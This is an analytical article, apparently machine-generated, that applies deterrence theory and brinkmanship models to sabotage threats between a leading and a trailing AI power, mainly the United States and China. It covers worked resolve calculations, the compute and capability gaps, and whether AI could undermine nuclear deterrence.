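# Balance of resolve between the leading and the trailing AI power

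## Threats, stakes and the gap between the leading and the trailing AI power

The balance of resolve is a comparison of how much risk each of two opponents will run in a dispute before giving way. The idea comes from deterrence theory, the study of how states use threats to influence one another, which American strategists developed during the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union. They reasoned that when neither side can overpower the other, strength alone does not decide the outcome. Other things equal, the side with more at stake will run more risk, and its opponent has more reason to believe its threats.

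Advances in AI may create a dispute between two states. Suppose that one, the leading power, is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The other, the trailing power, is behind but strong enough to attack the leader's AI projects. It believes superintelligence would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could stop the leader from achieving its aims. If no one could ever reverse that advantage, the trailing power would be permanently subordinate. So it threatens sabotage, which here means any deliberate attack on a rival's AI development, from secret computer intrusions to missile strikes. The leading power replies that it will carry on and will retaliate against any attack, which raises the question of which state to believe.

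In the main example the United States leads and China trails, though the reasoning applies to any pair of states in these positions.

### What makes a threat believable

Suppose two neighbours, Anna and Ben, both claim a strip of ground that Anna drives over to reach her garage. Ben plans to build a wall across it. Anna tells him she will sue if he does, and they know that a boundary suit can last for years and bankrupt them both.

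Suppose Anna tells Ben that she will harm him unless he does what she wants. This is a threat, and its credibility is the degree to which Ben believes she would carry it out, so Anna may be sincere without being credible. If Ben plans to build a wall and Anna threatens him before he starts, she is practising deterrence, which means using a threat to stop another side from doing something it has not yet done. If the wall is half built and she demands that he take it down, she is practising compellence, which means using a threat to make another side stop or undo something it is already doing. Threats against AI development have elements of both, because the leading power is already working on a system that does not yet exist. Whether a sabotage threat counts as defence or aggression is disputed.

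Each neighbour's stakes are the difference between getting their way and giving way. For Anna, that is the difference between a usable garage and years of parking in the street. For Ben, it is a slightly wider flower bed. Stakes therefore depend on the fallback as much as on the prize. If Anna could cheaply lay a second driveway on the other side of the house, she would have less at stake, even though the strip had not changed.

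Resolve is the largest risk of disaster that a side will run rather than give way. One can calculate it from the stakes and how bad the disaster would be. Anna might accept a one in five chance of bankruptcy rather than let Ben build the garage, while Ben might accept only one in fifty to build it. The balance of resolve then favours Anna, and Ben may well give up building even if he is richer and has the better lawyer. But he has to know these numbers at least roughly. If he thinks Anna would never go to court over a garage, he will build, and they may both go bankrupt in a dispute that he would have dropped had he understood her.

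A threat also depends on three conditions that people easily confuse: ability, interest and willingness. Anna needs the ability to carry out her threat, which means having the money for a lawyer. She also needs an interest in carrying it out. If courts in her town never order anyone to pull down a finished wall, she gains nothing by suing once the wall is up. Finally, she must be willing to accept the losses, because even a suit she expects to win could ruin her before it is decided. In the AI case, a trailing power may own missiles that can reach a data centre but gain nothing from firing them if the leader has stored copies of the trained system elsewhere. Or it may stand to gain a great deal but be unwilling to risk the war that could follow. A government that displays its missiles therefore proves its ability to strike, but not its interest or willingness. High stakes give a state a motive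 to strike and a reason to accept losses, but they do not make it more able to strike.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) built the sabotage threat into a general account of relations between AI powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They proposed that rival states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack (a second-strike capability).

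*Superintelligence Strategy* treats one state's bid for a "strategic monopoly" as the trigger for attacks by its rivals. It argues that the likeliest route to such a monopoly is through AI systems that carry out AI research with no human involvement. Its example is an AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. Rivals would fear that the leader might lose control of the resulting AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control, which would leave every other state at its mercy. A state can expect an attack as soon as any one rival judges its project an unacceptable risk.

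The rivals threaten a series of escalating measures, starting with spying. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished system performs worse than expected and nobody can be sure why. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare this with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and the power stations that supply them, then physical strikes, which Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivals would probably not need, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

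They expect restraint because attacking an AI project costs far less than defending one. No one can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and give no protection against hackers or disloyal staff. A state that wants a monopoly must therefore assume that its rivals will cripple the project before it is finished, so it has little reason to try. They argue that the AI superpowers are already in this position, and that restraint requires no treaty, only that each government recognise its situation.

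The proposal works only if the leader believes the threats. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, writing that each side's readiness to attack "must be common knowledge". Yet most of their evidence concerns the ability to attack. They infer a rival's interest in attacking from its need to survive, arguing that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". They offer much less evidence that a rival would be willing to face retaliation. They recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so the two cases show that governments and their critics consider such attacks, but not that governments carry them out.

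Another passage of the same work is in tension with the expectation of restraint. It warns that racing governments might accept a risk of ten per cent or more of losing control of their AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival, and it cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A leader willing to take that risk might not stop for fear of losing a data centre. This reasoning implies that both sides have high resolve, and it does not settle which would give way first.

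### How far behind China is

A state that trails by a few months, and expects the gap to stay that size, has little reason to fear subordination. That fear is reasonable only if the lead is already large or is about to grow. As of December 2026, the evidence about the lead's current size and the evidence about its likely growth point in different directions.

Most published estimates compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, with closed models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls. The comparison is a rough proxy for China against the United States, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap as of 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337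 on an index designed to compare models over time. The first publicly available closed model to reach that score, Claude Fable 5.1 from the American company Anthropic, had done so 93 days earlier. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, lagged by 177 days.

A figure like this grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release and then drops. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, or 52 if the release is dated to 23 October, when customers could first use the model through Moonshot's service. Willison (2026) recorded in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, at the October launch, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi second in the world on its main index, with 55 points against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The near-tie ended seventeen days later, when Anthropic released Fable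 5.2. These dates also cover only public models, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

Other measures show a wider gap between the two sides. Kimi came 13th among all models in a ranking based on how agents perform for real users, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home. *How far behind are open models?*, a spring 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public data, but eight to ten months on those with private data. One plausible reason is that developers can tune a model, on purpose or by accident, to questions they have seen, in which case public scores understate the gap. The research institute Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general capability index for the first part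 of 2026. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, writing in November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months.

The gap in cyber capability matters because the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder consist largely of hacking. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the institute's newsletter, that the best open-weight model for cyber work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of March and its GPT-5.5 of April, while the leading models scored 171. They add that some of the scores are based on only a few tests. Government testers got broadly similar results with the previous version, GLM-5.2. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found it about four months behind on narrow tasks and seven on longer operations,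 a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the American testing centre, judged it still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

A power that is six months behind can still do serious harm. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief* an offline experiment in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. A state's own hackers may have better tools than anything its companies give away, so the published gap is a poor guide to whether China could damage an American training run. It is more relevant to how fast the American lead might grow.

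The gap in computing power (compute) is much larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. The American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data. China has a larger share of the world's chips, about 18 per cent, but many of them are weaker models, partly because of American export controls. Dan Wang puts the ratio of total American to Chinese compute at roughly seven to one.

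Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts America's advantage in compute at nine to one and argues that it matters more than a few months' head start in research, because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research and chips increasingly take the place of researchers. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Because research does not divide neatly among many workers, that might make its progress about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. If the American laboratory started three months ahead, measured in months of the Chinese laboratory's work, and kept up that pace, it would be a year ahead after ten months.

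This calculation assumes that no American research leaks to China. Parrack warns that China could wipe out much or all of the research lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, copying the methods behind it, or training its own models on the output of American ones. American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. A trailing power that can catch up by theft has less to fear from being behind, and less reason to risk a war over it, as long as the theft keeps working.

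## Resolve as the largest risk of disaster a side will run

Quantifying a state's resolve from its hopes and fears about AI requires a model of how a standoff unfolds. Deterrence theorists built such a model, called brinkmanship, for crises between nuclear powers. In this model, two sides let a shared danger grow until one finds it intolerable and gives way, or until the disaster happens.

### Threats that leave something to chance

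Two nuclear powers with second-strike capabilities can each do the other more damage in a war than any dispute is worth. But a government that carried out a threat to do so would bring on its own destruction, so its rival has good reason to doubt the threat. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, asked why nuclear weapons still let one side put pressure on the other.

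*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) offered a way round this problem, "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never start a nuclear war on purpose may still take a step that makes one more likely, such as putting its forces on alert or beginning a limited conventional war. It can credibly threaten that step because it will probably survive it. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) lists several ways that conventional fighting could get out of control. For example, a soldier might misread a map, or one side might bomb communications that the other needs to control its nuclear weapons. Attacks on a data centre's power supply and network links could also disrupt control of nuclear weapons if military users share them.

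*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) restates a form of the theory in which the two sides take turns. Suppose the trailing power demands that the leader stop training its next system, and puts its missile forces on alert to back the demand. The leader can give way, which ends the crisis, or escalate, perhaps by sending bombers towards the trailing power's coast. Escalating carries some risk of disaster, here a nuclear war. If no disaster follows, the trailing power faces the same choice. With a 10 per cent risk at each step, the total risk is 27 per cent after three steps and 47 per cent after six.

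In Powell's version, the sides don't take turns. The risk rises with time, and each side decides how long to hold on. Powell compares this to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The side willing to bid more wins, but both sides run the amount of risk that the loser bid, because the crisis lasts until the less determined side quits. A state that knows it will lose has no reason to enter, since it would run the risk and still have to give way. Crises therefore arise only when it is unclear which side is more resolute, so that each can believe the other will quit first.

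Powell points out that a state in this model may hate every step of brinkmanship and still prefer it to backing down, although critics have often taken brinkmanship to mean recklessness.

### From three payoffs to one number

Each side cares about three outcomes: winning because the other side gives way, giving way itself, and suffering the disaster. Its payoffs from these are w, s and d respectively, with w > s > d.

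Suppose a side knows that its rival will give way once the total risk has reached r, provided that disaster has not struck first. If it holds on until then, it gets w with probability 1 − r and d with probability r, so its expected payoff is (1 − r)w + rd. If it gives way now, it gets s for certain. It will hold on as long as the first quantity is at least as large as the second. The largest risk it will accept, R, is the one at which the two are equal:

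(1 − R)w + Rd = s

Rearranging gives

R = (w − s) / (w − d)

Powell writes s and d as positive costs, so the published formula has plus signs where this one has minus signs, but the quantity is the same.

The numerator is the side's stakes, or how much worse giving way is for it than winning. The denominator is how much worse disaster is than winning. Resolve (R) is therefore close to 0 when giving way is almost as good as winning, and close to 1 when it is almost as bad as disaster.

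A government that took the slogan "Better dead than Red" literally would think giving way was worse than disaster, and its R would be above 1. It could say believably that it would fight a war rather than submit, so it would not need to leave anything to chance. Powell therefore limits the model to disputes in which both sides regard some outcome as worse than giving in, and in which their actions can affect the risk of that outcome.

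R does not depend on the scale used to measure a side's payoffs. Like a temperature scale, a payoff scale has an arbitrary zero point and unit size. Multiplying all of one side's payoffs by a positive number a and adding any number b turns the formula into a(w − s) / a(w − d), because b cancels out in each difference. The a then cancels too, so R is unchanged. An analyst can therefore compare two governments without deciding whether subordination would hurt a Chinese leader more than an American president. The analyst divides each side's loss from giving way by that side's own loss from disaster, then compares the two fractions.

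R is the maximum risk a state will run, and it would normally stop well short of that. A state should run the full risk R only if it is sure that doing so will make the other side give way. In an example Powell worked through, a state's resolve is 10 per cent and each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's is 10 per cent or less. The state ends up running a risk of about 1.5 per cent, because holding on longer would improve its chance of winning by too little to justify the extra danger.

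### A worked example

The payoffs in the table are illustrative and do not come from any government. The status quo, in which the leader is ahead and neither side has attacked, is 0, and nuclear war is −100 for each side. In the starting case, the trailing power gains only a little if the leader stops, because it is still behind, but it expects permanent subordination if the leader continues. The leader hopes to gain a great deal from superintelligence and regards stopping as a modest loss.

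| Case | w | s | d | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing power, starting case | 10 | −80 | −100 | 0.82 |
| Leader, starting case | 60 | −10 | −100 | 0.44 |
| Leader thinks its rival will overtake it if it stops | 60 | −70 | −100 | 0.81 |
| Trailing power thinks it can catch up | 10 | −30 | −100 | 0.36 |
| Defences halve the leader's loss in a war | 60 | −10 | −50 | 0.64 |

In the starting case, the trailing power's resolve is 90/110 and the leader's is 70/160. If each step in the crisis carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, the leader would accept up to five steps to win, and the trailing power would accept up to sixteen. A leader that knew this would stop its project as soon as it received the threat.

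If the leader believes that its rival will overtake it during any pause, its payoff from giving way drops to −70 and the two sides are almost equally resolute. At −71 the leader would be more resolute. If the trailing power believes that it can catch up later, its resolve falls below the leader's. Halving the leader's loss in a war narrows the gap, but defences alone would have to remove about three quarters of the loss to make the leader as resolute as its rival.

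The size of the prize has little effect on the trailing power's resolve, because giving way is already almost as bad for it as disaster. If it thought that stopping the leader would let it take the lead itself, its w would rise from 10 to 60, but its resolve would rise only from 0.82 to 0.88.

Putting subordination at −80 is a strong assumption, because it means the trailing power's government would be indifferent between certain subordination and an 80 per cent chance of nuclear war with a 20 per cent chance of keeping the status quo. Most people would think nuclear war far worse than that implies. If war is −1,000 for both sides and nothing else changes, the trailing power's R falls to 0.09 and the leader's to 0.07. The trailing power still has more resolve, but its advantage is much less secure. The leader would now overtake it if stopping meant a loss of 35, rather than the 71 needed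 before. A trailing power that exaggerates in its speeches how bad subordination would be may therefore be trying to hide how narrow its advantage is.

Subordination is not certain either. Suppose the trailing power expects that giving way will lead either to permanent subordination, worth −80, or to a lag it can recover from, worth −10. Its s is then the average of the two, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. With war back at −100, it is more resolute than the leader only if it puts the chance of permanent subordination above about 40 per cent.

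The rule that the side with more at stake will run more risk favours the trailing power only if the trailing power thinks that falling behind is probably permanent and nearly as bad as war, and the leader thinks that it can stop without losing much. These beliefs are in tension, because if superintelligence would give its first owner permanent control, a leader that stops while its rival continues has as much to fear as the trailing power does. The leader loses little by stopping only if both sides stop, or if the trailing power is too far behind to use the pause.

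Powell concluded that when a small nuclear state faces the United States and the survival of its regime is at issue, the balance of resolve will usually favour the regime, because it will run greater risks to stay in power than Washington will run to remove it. When regime survival is not directly at issue, he thinks the balance may be unclear. A trailing power that wants to convince the leader of its resolve will therefore present the leader's AI project as a threat to its own survival. Whether the leader agrees depends on its beliefs about what AI can do, which a missile test cannot change.

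A state with less at stake may still be able to deter its opponent. Seibt (2026), writing for the US Army War College's *War Room*, considers the dispute over Taiwan, where China's ruling party regards gaining the island as vital, whereas a war with another great power would do Americans great harm. Seibt suggests that a threat that leaves something to chance might deter an invasion, since Washington would not have to convince Beijing that it would deliberately choose a major war. But Seibt calls this strategy precarious because it depends on how Chinese leaders calculate.

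### How military power feeds resolve

Kroenig argues that a larger nuclear arsenal increases a state's resolve, through d, even when both sides can destroy each other. The state with the superior arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war than its opponent does, so it can run a greater risk before giving way. Kroenig uses this to explain why superior states win crises, and reports that they did so more often across 52 pairings of opponents. On this account, resolve depends on power as well as on what each side wants, so power and resolve are not rival explanations.

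In the worked example, if the leader's larger arsenal would make a war twice as bad for the trailing power, the trailing power's d becomes −200 and its R falls from 0.82 to 0.43, just below the leader's 0.44. This happens even though nothing about AI has changed and the trailing power dreads subordination as much as before. The argument works only if a government treats the additional destruction as an additional loss. A government that regards losing ten cities as the end of its country, and losing a hundred as no worse, would have the same d in either case.

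Defences change the same part of the formula. After President George W. Bush ordered the deployment of a national missile defence in December 2002, Powell used the brinkmanship model to analyse its effects. A system with effectiveness e, between 0 and 1, multiplies the expected loss from an attack by (1 − e). The United States would then behave as if its resolve were higher, which Powell calls an increase in "effective resolve". It would be more likely to intervene against a small nuclear state, and that state would be more likely to back down.

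These effects are small unless the defence is very good. In the model, the defence also creates a danger even if nobody makes a mistake. A moderately effective defence makes the United States push harder, and if its opponent was clearly more resolute before, it becomes less obvious which side will give way. The chance that a crisis gets out of control rises, and so does the chance that a nuclear weapon hits an American city, until the defence is extremely effective. Powell found that the defence would have to be almost flawless before an attack became less likely than with no defence. The design target was 95 per cent effectiveness against a small attack. William Perry, a former defence secretary, expected 80 to 90 per cent on the test range and much less in use.

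Halving d in the table shows the same thing on a smaller scale. It raises the leader's resolve from 0.44 to 0.64, closer to the trailing power's 0.82. Since neither government would know these figures exactly, a gap that was once clear to both could become disputed, and the leader might refuse a demand it would once have accepted.

In the standard model, however, military strength can only change the size of the disaster and cannot help a state win the dispute by force. Powell later tried to correct this in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015). A state that uses more military power improves its prospects on the battlefield but makes escalation to nuclear war more likely. Powell found that the more likely the balance of resolve is to favour the defender, the less military power the challenger will use. When extra force raises the risk more sharply, violent conflicts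 become less likely and minor ones more likely.

For AI, this suggests that some of the threats in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction may be credible even if others are not. A trailing power that doubts it is the more resolute side might regularly hack a data centre but never fire missiles at it. The greater the danger that a missile strike would lead to nuclear war, the more attractive hacking becomes. If one treats the saboteur as the challenger, a resolute leader should expect small, frequent sabotage.

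*Threading the Needle* (2025), an article on coercion in nuclear crises, argues that a threat of limited conventional success can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent, and that the challenger needs an option that will work militarily without reaching the level of escalation it wants to avoid. Covert sabotage of an AI project could be such an option, but only if it does enough damage to matter and the leader does not treat it as an act of war.

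Schram's model has the same trade-off but leads to different advice. The danger of nuclear war grows the longer the fighting lasts. If the defender's chance of winning a conventional war is p, the war ends by conventional means at a rate of α / (p(1 − p)), where α is a constant. That rate is lowest when the sides are evenly matched. Nuclear escalation occurs at a constant rate, n, which measures how accident-prone the situation is. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is n divided by the sum of the two rates. With α = 1 and n = 0.5, that chance is 11 per cent in an even war and 4 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning.

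A state may therefore reduce the nuclear danger by hitting harder, if that ends the fighting sooner. Schram uses this to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so decisively, when earlier theories, including Powell's, would predict restraint. The argument does not show that a trailing power would be safer launching one large strike on the leader's data centres than hacking them for years. Hungary was inside the Soviet sphere, while most of the leader's data centres are likely to be on its own territory, where even a brief attack could provoke a long war. Schram leaves for future research the possibility that a larger first strike carries a greater risk of escalation, and in the AI case that may determine which option is safer.

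### Patience, honour and appetite for risk

Two governments in the same position may behave differently. In the abstract of a talk at UC Santa Barbara (2012), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer asked why France fought on after nearly a third of a million of its soldiers were killed, wounded or missing at Verdun, while the United States halted operations in Somalia after losing 18 in Mogadishu. France had far more at stake, which explains part of the difference, but Kertzer argues that resolve comes from the interaction between a situation and the traits of the people who face it.

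NSI's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), a summary of a later talk, lists the traits as attitudes to time, attitudes to risk, concern for honour, and self-control. These traits determine how heavily a person weighs the losses that the situation attaches to fighting or backing down, including damage to reputation. Someone who cares a great deal about honour will find a public retreat more painful than someone who does not, even if both lose the same territory or AI project.

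Resolve depends heavily on how much a government discounts the future, because war would come at once and subordination might take years. Suppose the trailing power's government expects subordination to begin in ten years. If it discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, the loss of 80 counts as 49 today, and its R falls from 0.82 to 0.54. At 10 per cent a year, the loss counts as 31 and R is 0.37, below the leading power's 0.44. A new political leader in the trailing power could therefore reverse the balance of resolve, even if neither country's AI programme changed.

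Kertzer tested the theory in two ways. First, participants in a laboratory experiment and in a survey of a representative sample of Americans considered possible military interventions. Kertzer varied the situation and separately measured the participants' traits with questions unrelated to politics. Second, Kertzer studied great powers' military interventions between 1946 and 2003. *Resolve in international politics* (Kertzer 2019) reports that situation and traits worked in combination, and that the traits were especially important. Resolve also helped to explain outcomes when Kertzer measured it without looking at who had won. This answers the common complaint that analysts see a state prevail and then credit it with more resolve.

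*Resolve, Time, and Risk* (2017), Kertzer's article on the experiments, adds that different kinds of people are more sensitive to different costs of war. A threat that frightens one government may not frighten its successor, even if the stakes are unchanged.

A defender of the formula could accept all this and say that w, s and d already include these traits. Payoffs describe what a particular government cares about, and a government obsessed with honour has a lower s. That reply keeps the formula valid but makes it less useful, because an outsider can estimate the situation from chip counts and military budgets but can't learn much from them about a leader's patience. The evidence is also limited, because most of it concerns interventions, many of them in much weaker countries. A leader who would persevere in such a war might still back down when faced with a one in ten chance of losing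 Shanghai or Los Angeles.

### What the model leaves out

The status quo does not appear in the formula. It was 0 in the worked example, but any other number would have given the same values of R. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare regards neglect of the status quo as a serious fault in classical deterrence theory. A state's satisfaction with the status quo determines whether it will start a dispute.

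High resolve is neither sufficient nor always necessary to deter a rival. Zagare calls a threat credible if the side making it would rather fight than concede, and capable if its target prefers the status quo to the fight. Suppose the trailing power would certainly respond to a new AI project with a hacking campaign that delays it by two months. The threat is credible, but a leader who prefers a delayed project to no project will go ahead anyway. Now suppose that neither side would go to war over the project, and that the leader would abandon it if the trailing power resisted. If a public retreat would leave the leader worse off than never starting, it may not start. The trailing power then deters the project even though it was bluffing about war.

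Powell's simple model also holds the payoffs constant throughout the crisis, but in an AI race the leader's researchers can keep working during negotiations. If the lead grows as quickly as Parrack estimates it could, a delay of several months could give the leader much of what it wants without further escalation. The trailing power would then have to act early or lose its chance, and the leader would have good reason to prolong negotiations.

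The brinkmanship model's largest omission is that the trailing power may gain from sabotage even if the leader never gives way. In brinkmanship, escalation matters because it raises the risk both sides share. A state that puts its missiles on alert, for example, gains nothing if the other side ignores the alert. Sabotage can also do direct damage by destroying chips, corrupting a training run or cutting off a data centre's electricity.

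The damage would also change the leader's payoffs, which could lower or raise its resolve. In the starting case, the leader's R is 0.44. If an attack set back the project so badly that winning was worth 40 instead of 60, R would fall to 0.36. But retreat after an attack might look like surrender to force. If that also lowered the leader's payoff from giving way from −10 to −40, R would rise to 0.57, and the trailing power would face a more determined opponent than before the attack.

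## What the trailing power stands to lose

In the worked example, the trailing power was more resolute than the leader only if it put the chance of permanent subordination above about 40 per cent. To put the chance that high, its government has to believe that a lead in AI will turn into a decisive strategic advantage, that the advantage will be permanent, and that the leader will use it against the trailing power. It also has to reach these beliefs while it can still act on them.

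Permanent subordination requires all of the first three conditions, so their probabilities multiply. A government that thought each one 74 per cent likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance of subordination at just over 40 per cent. If it gave any one of them an even chance, it would have to be about 90 per cent sure of each of the other two to reach the same figure.

### From a lead in AI to a decisive advantage

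The best argument for the first premise, which also underlies Parrack's calculation, is that a small lead can grow as AI systems take over AI research. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how the leader could then interfere with its rivals' AI projects while it built up an economic, then an industrial and finally a military advantage, perhaps including new kinds of weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state facing a rival that alone has superintelligence to the Aztecs facing the conquistadors.

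Evidence that the acceleration has begun grew stronger in the autumn of 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published in 2025.

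All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world and no AI. In August, the most bullish of them gave this only even odds of happening before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts depend heavily on an estimate for one company, and they concern the speed of research, whereas the premise concerns power over other states.

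Opinion is more divided on whether capability would turn into power. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, writing in November 2026, also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the systems can do. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If that gap persists, AI could transform coding long before it transforms warfare.

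*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is imminent or already exists, and examines what a state could do with it. It defines AGI as AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. It concludes that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A government would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it might not be able to turn AGI into power at all.

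CNAS identifies five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and wider political effects. Some of these could hurt the leader, which may lose power by being first if it loses control of its AI or if its society starts to break down as machines take over people's work. This argument is weaker for superintelligence, which would be far more capable than AGI as CNAS defines it.

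The political scientist James Fearon makes a related argument, which also covers superintelligence, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025). If an AI system produces a brilliant design for a swarm of military drones, someone still has to build the factories, and the armed forces still have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. The people making those decisions will disagree and keep information from one another, however intelligent the original design is.

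In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argues that superintelligence will come in many small steps and reach some fields long before others, so there would be no single moment when one state could impose its will on everyone else. Even where AI helps a great deal, people will need years to test its discoveries and manufacture what it designs.

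These obstacles would slow the trailing power as well. If both sides need five years to turn an advance in AI into a working weapon, and the leader's AI is one year ahead, the leader's weapons will also be one year ahead. A one-year lead in weapons has seldom decided anything between great powers, so the first premise holds only if weapons improve enormously during the lead.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research might cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. A state that could buy ten times as much for its money could overwhelm a rival's conventional forces without inventing anything exotic, provided its factories sped up along with its laboratories. A long lead could therefore plausibly bring economic and conventional military superiority. To make that superiority decisive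 and permanent, the leader would also have to overcome the rival's nuclear weapons.

### Whether the advantage would last

An advantage lasts only until the trailing power catches up, and copying a discovery usually takes less effort than making it. Delaney points out that the leader may never have a large lead if progress is fairly slow, or if China can still steal models after AI has begun to speed up research. The United States would face the same choice if it trailed, and CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first.

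Stealing the leader's models might not be enough, because the trailing power would have to run them on its own chips. With a seventh of the leader's computing power, which is Dan Wang's estimate for China, it could run about a seventh as many copies. If those copies did the research, the trailing power would soon fall behind again. It would also have to keep stealing, because stolen models would go out of date faster as research accelerated. Meanwhile, the leader would have better and better AI to guard its secrets.

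But staying ahead does not make the leader's advantage permanent. To make it permanent, the leader would have to be able to stop the trailing power from building chip factories and data centres, by force if necessary, and a nuclear power can respond to force with nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the most important question about the race is whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence, because the winner will not rule the world if deterrence holds.

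They doubt that AGI could easily disable a large nuclear arsenal, partly because the technology is so old. The first bombs contained no computers, and a ballistic missile can work with 1950s electronics. Nobody can hack a weapon that isn't connected to a network, although the systems that transmit launch orders may be more vulnerable. Submarines can stay hidden in the ocean for long periods. Better sensors would make them easier to find, but physics limits how far usable information from engine noise can travel through churning seawater.

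Fearon's main objection to a disarming first strike is that too many things must go right. The attacker has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time, using thousands of pieces of equipment that it can never test together. If such an attack had 1,000 essential steps, each with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of success, the whole attack would have only a 37 per cent chance of succeeding. The defender can lower the odds further by using decoys or by moving weapons at random, since no intelligence can predict a random choice before it is made.

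Even a very good missile defence would not solve the leader's problem, because nuclear weapons can be delivered in other ways. Fearon notes that drug smugglers get huge quantities of contraband past determined governments, and that a state could smuggle in small bombs the same way. Russia, apparently worried by American missile defences, has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai. Fearon concedes that an AI capable of controlling the minds of generals would defeat all these measures, but thinks there might then be bigger problems than nuclear strategy.

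An almost perfect first strike might still be too dangerous to attempt. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called nuclear deterrence a key check on technologically powerful states. A summary of the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, gives the example of a strike that destroys 95 per cent of a rival's 600 warheads. The remaining 30 would be enough to devastate the attacker's largest cities.

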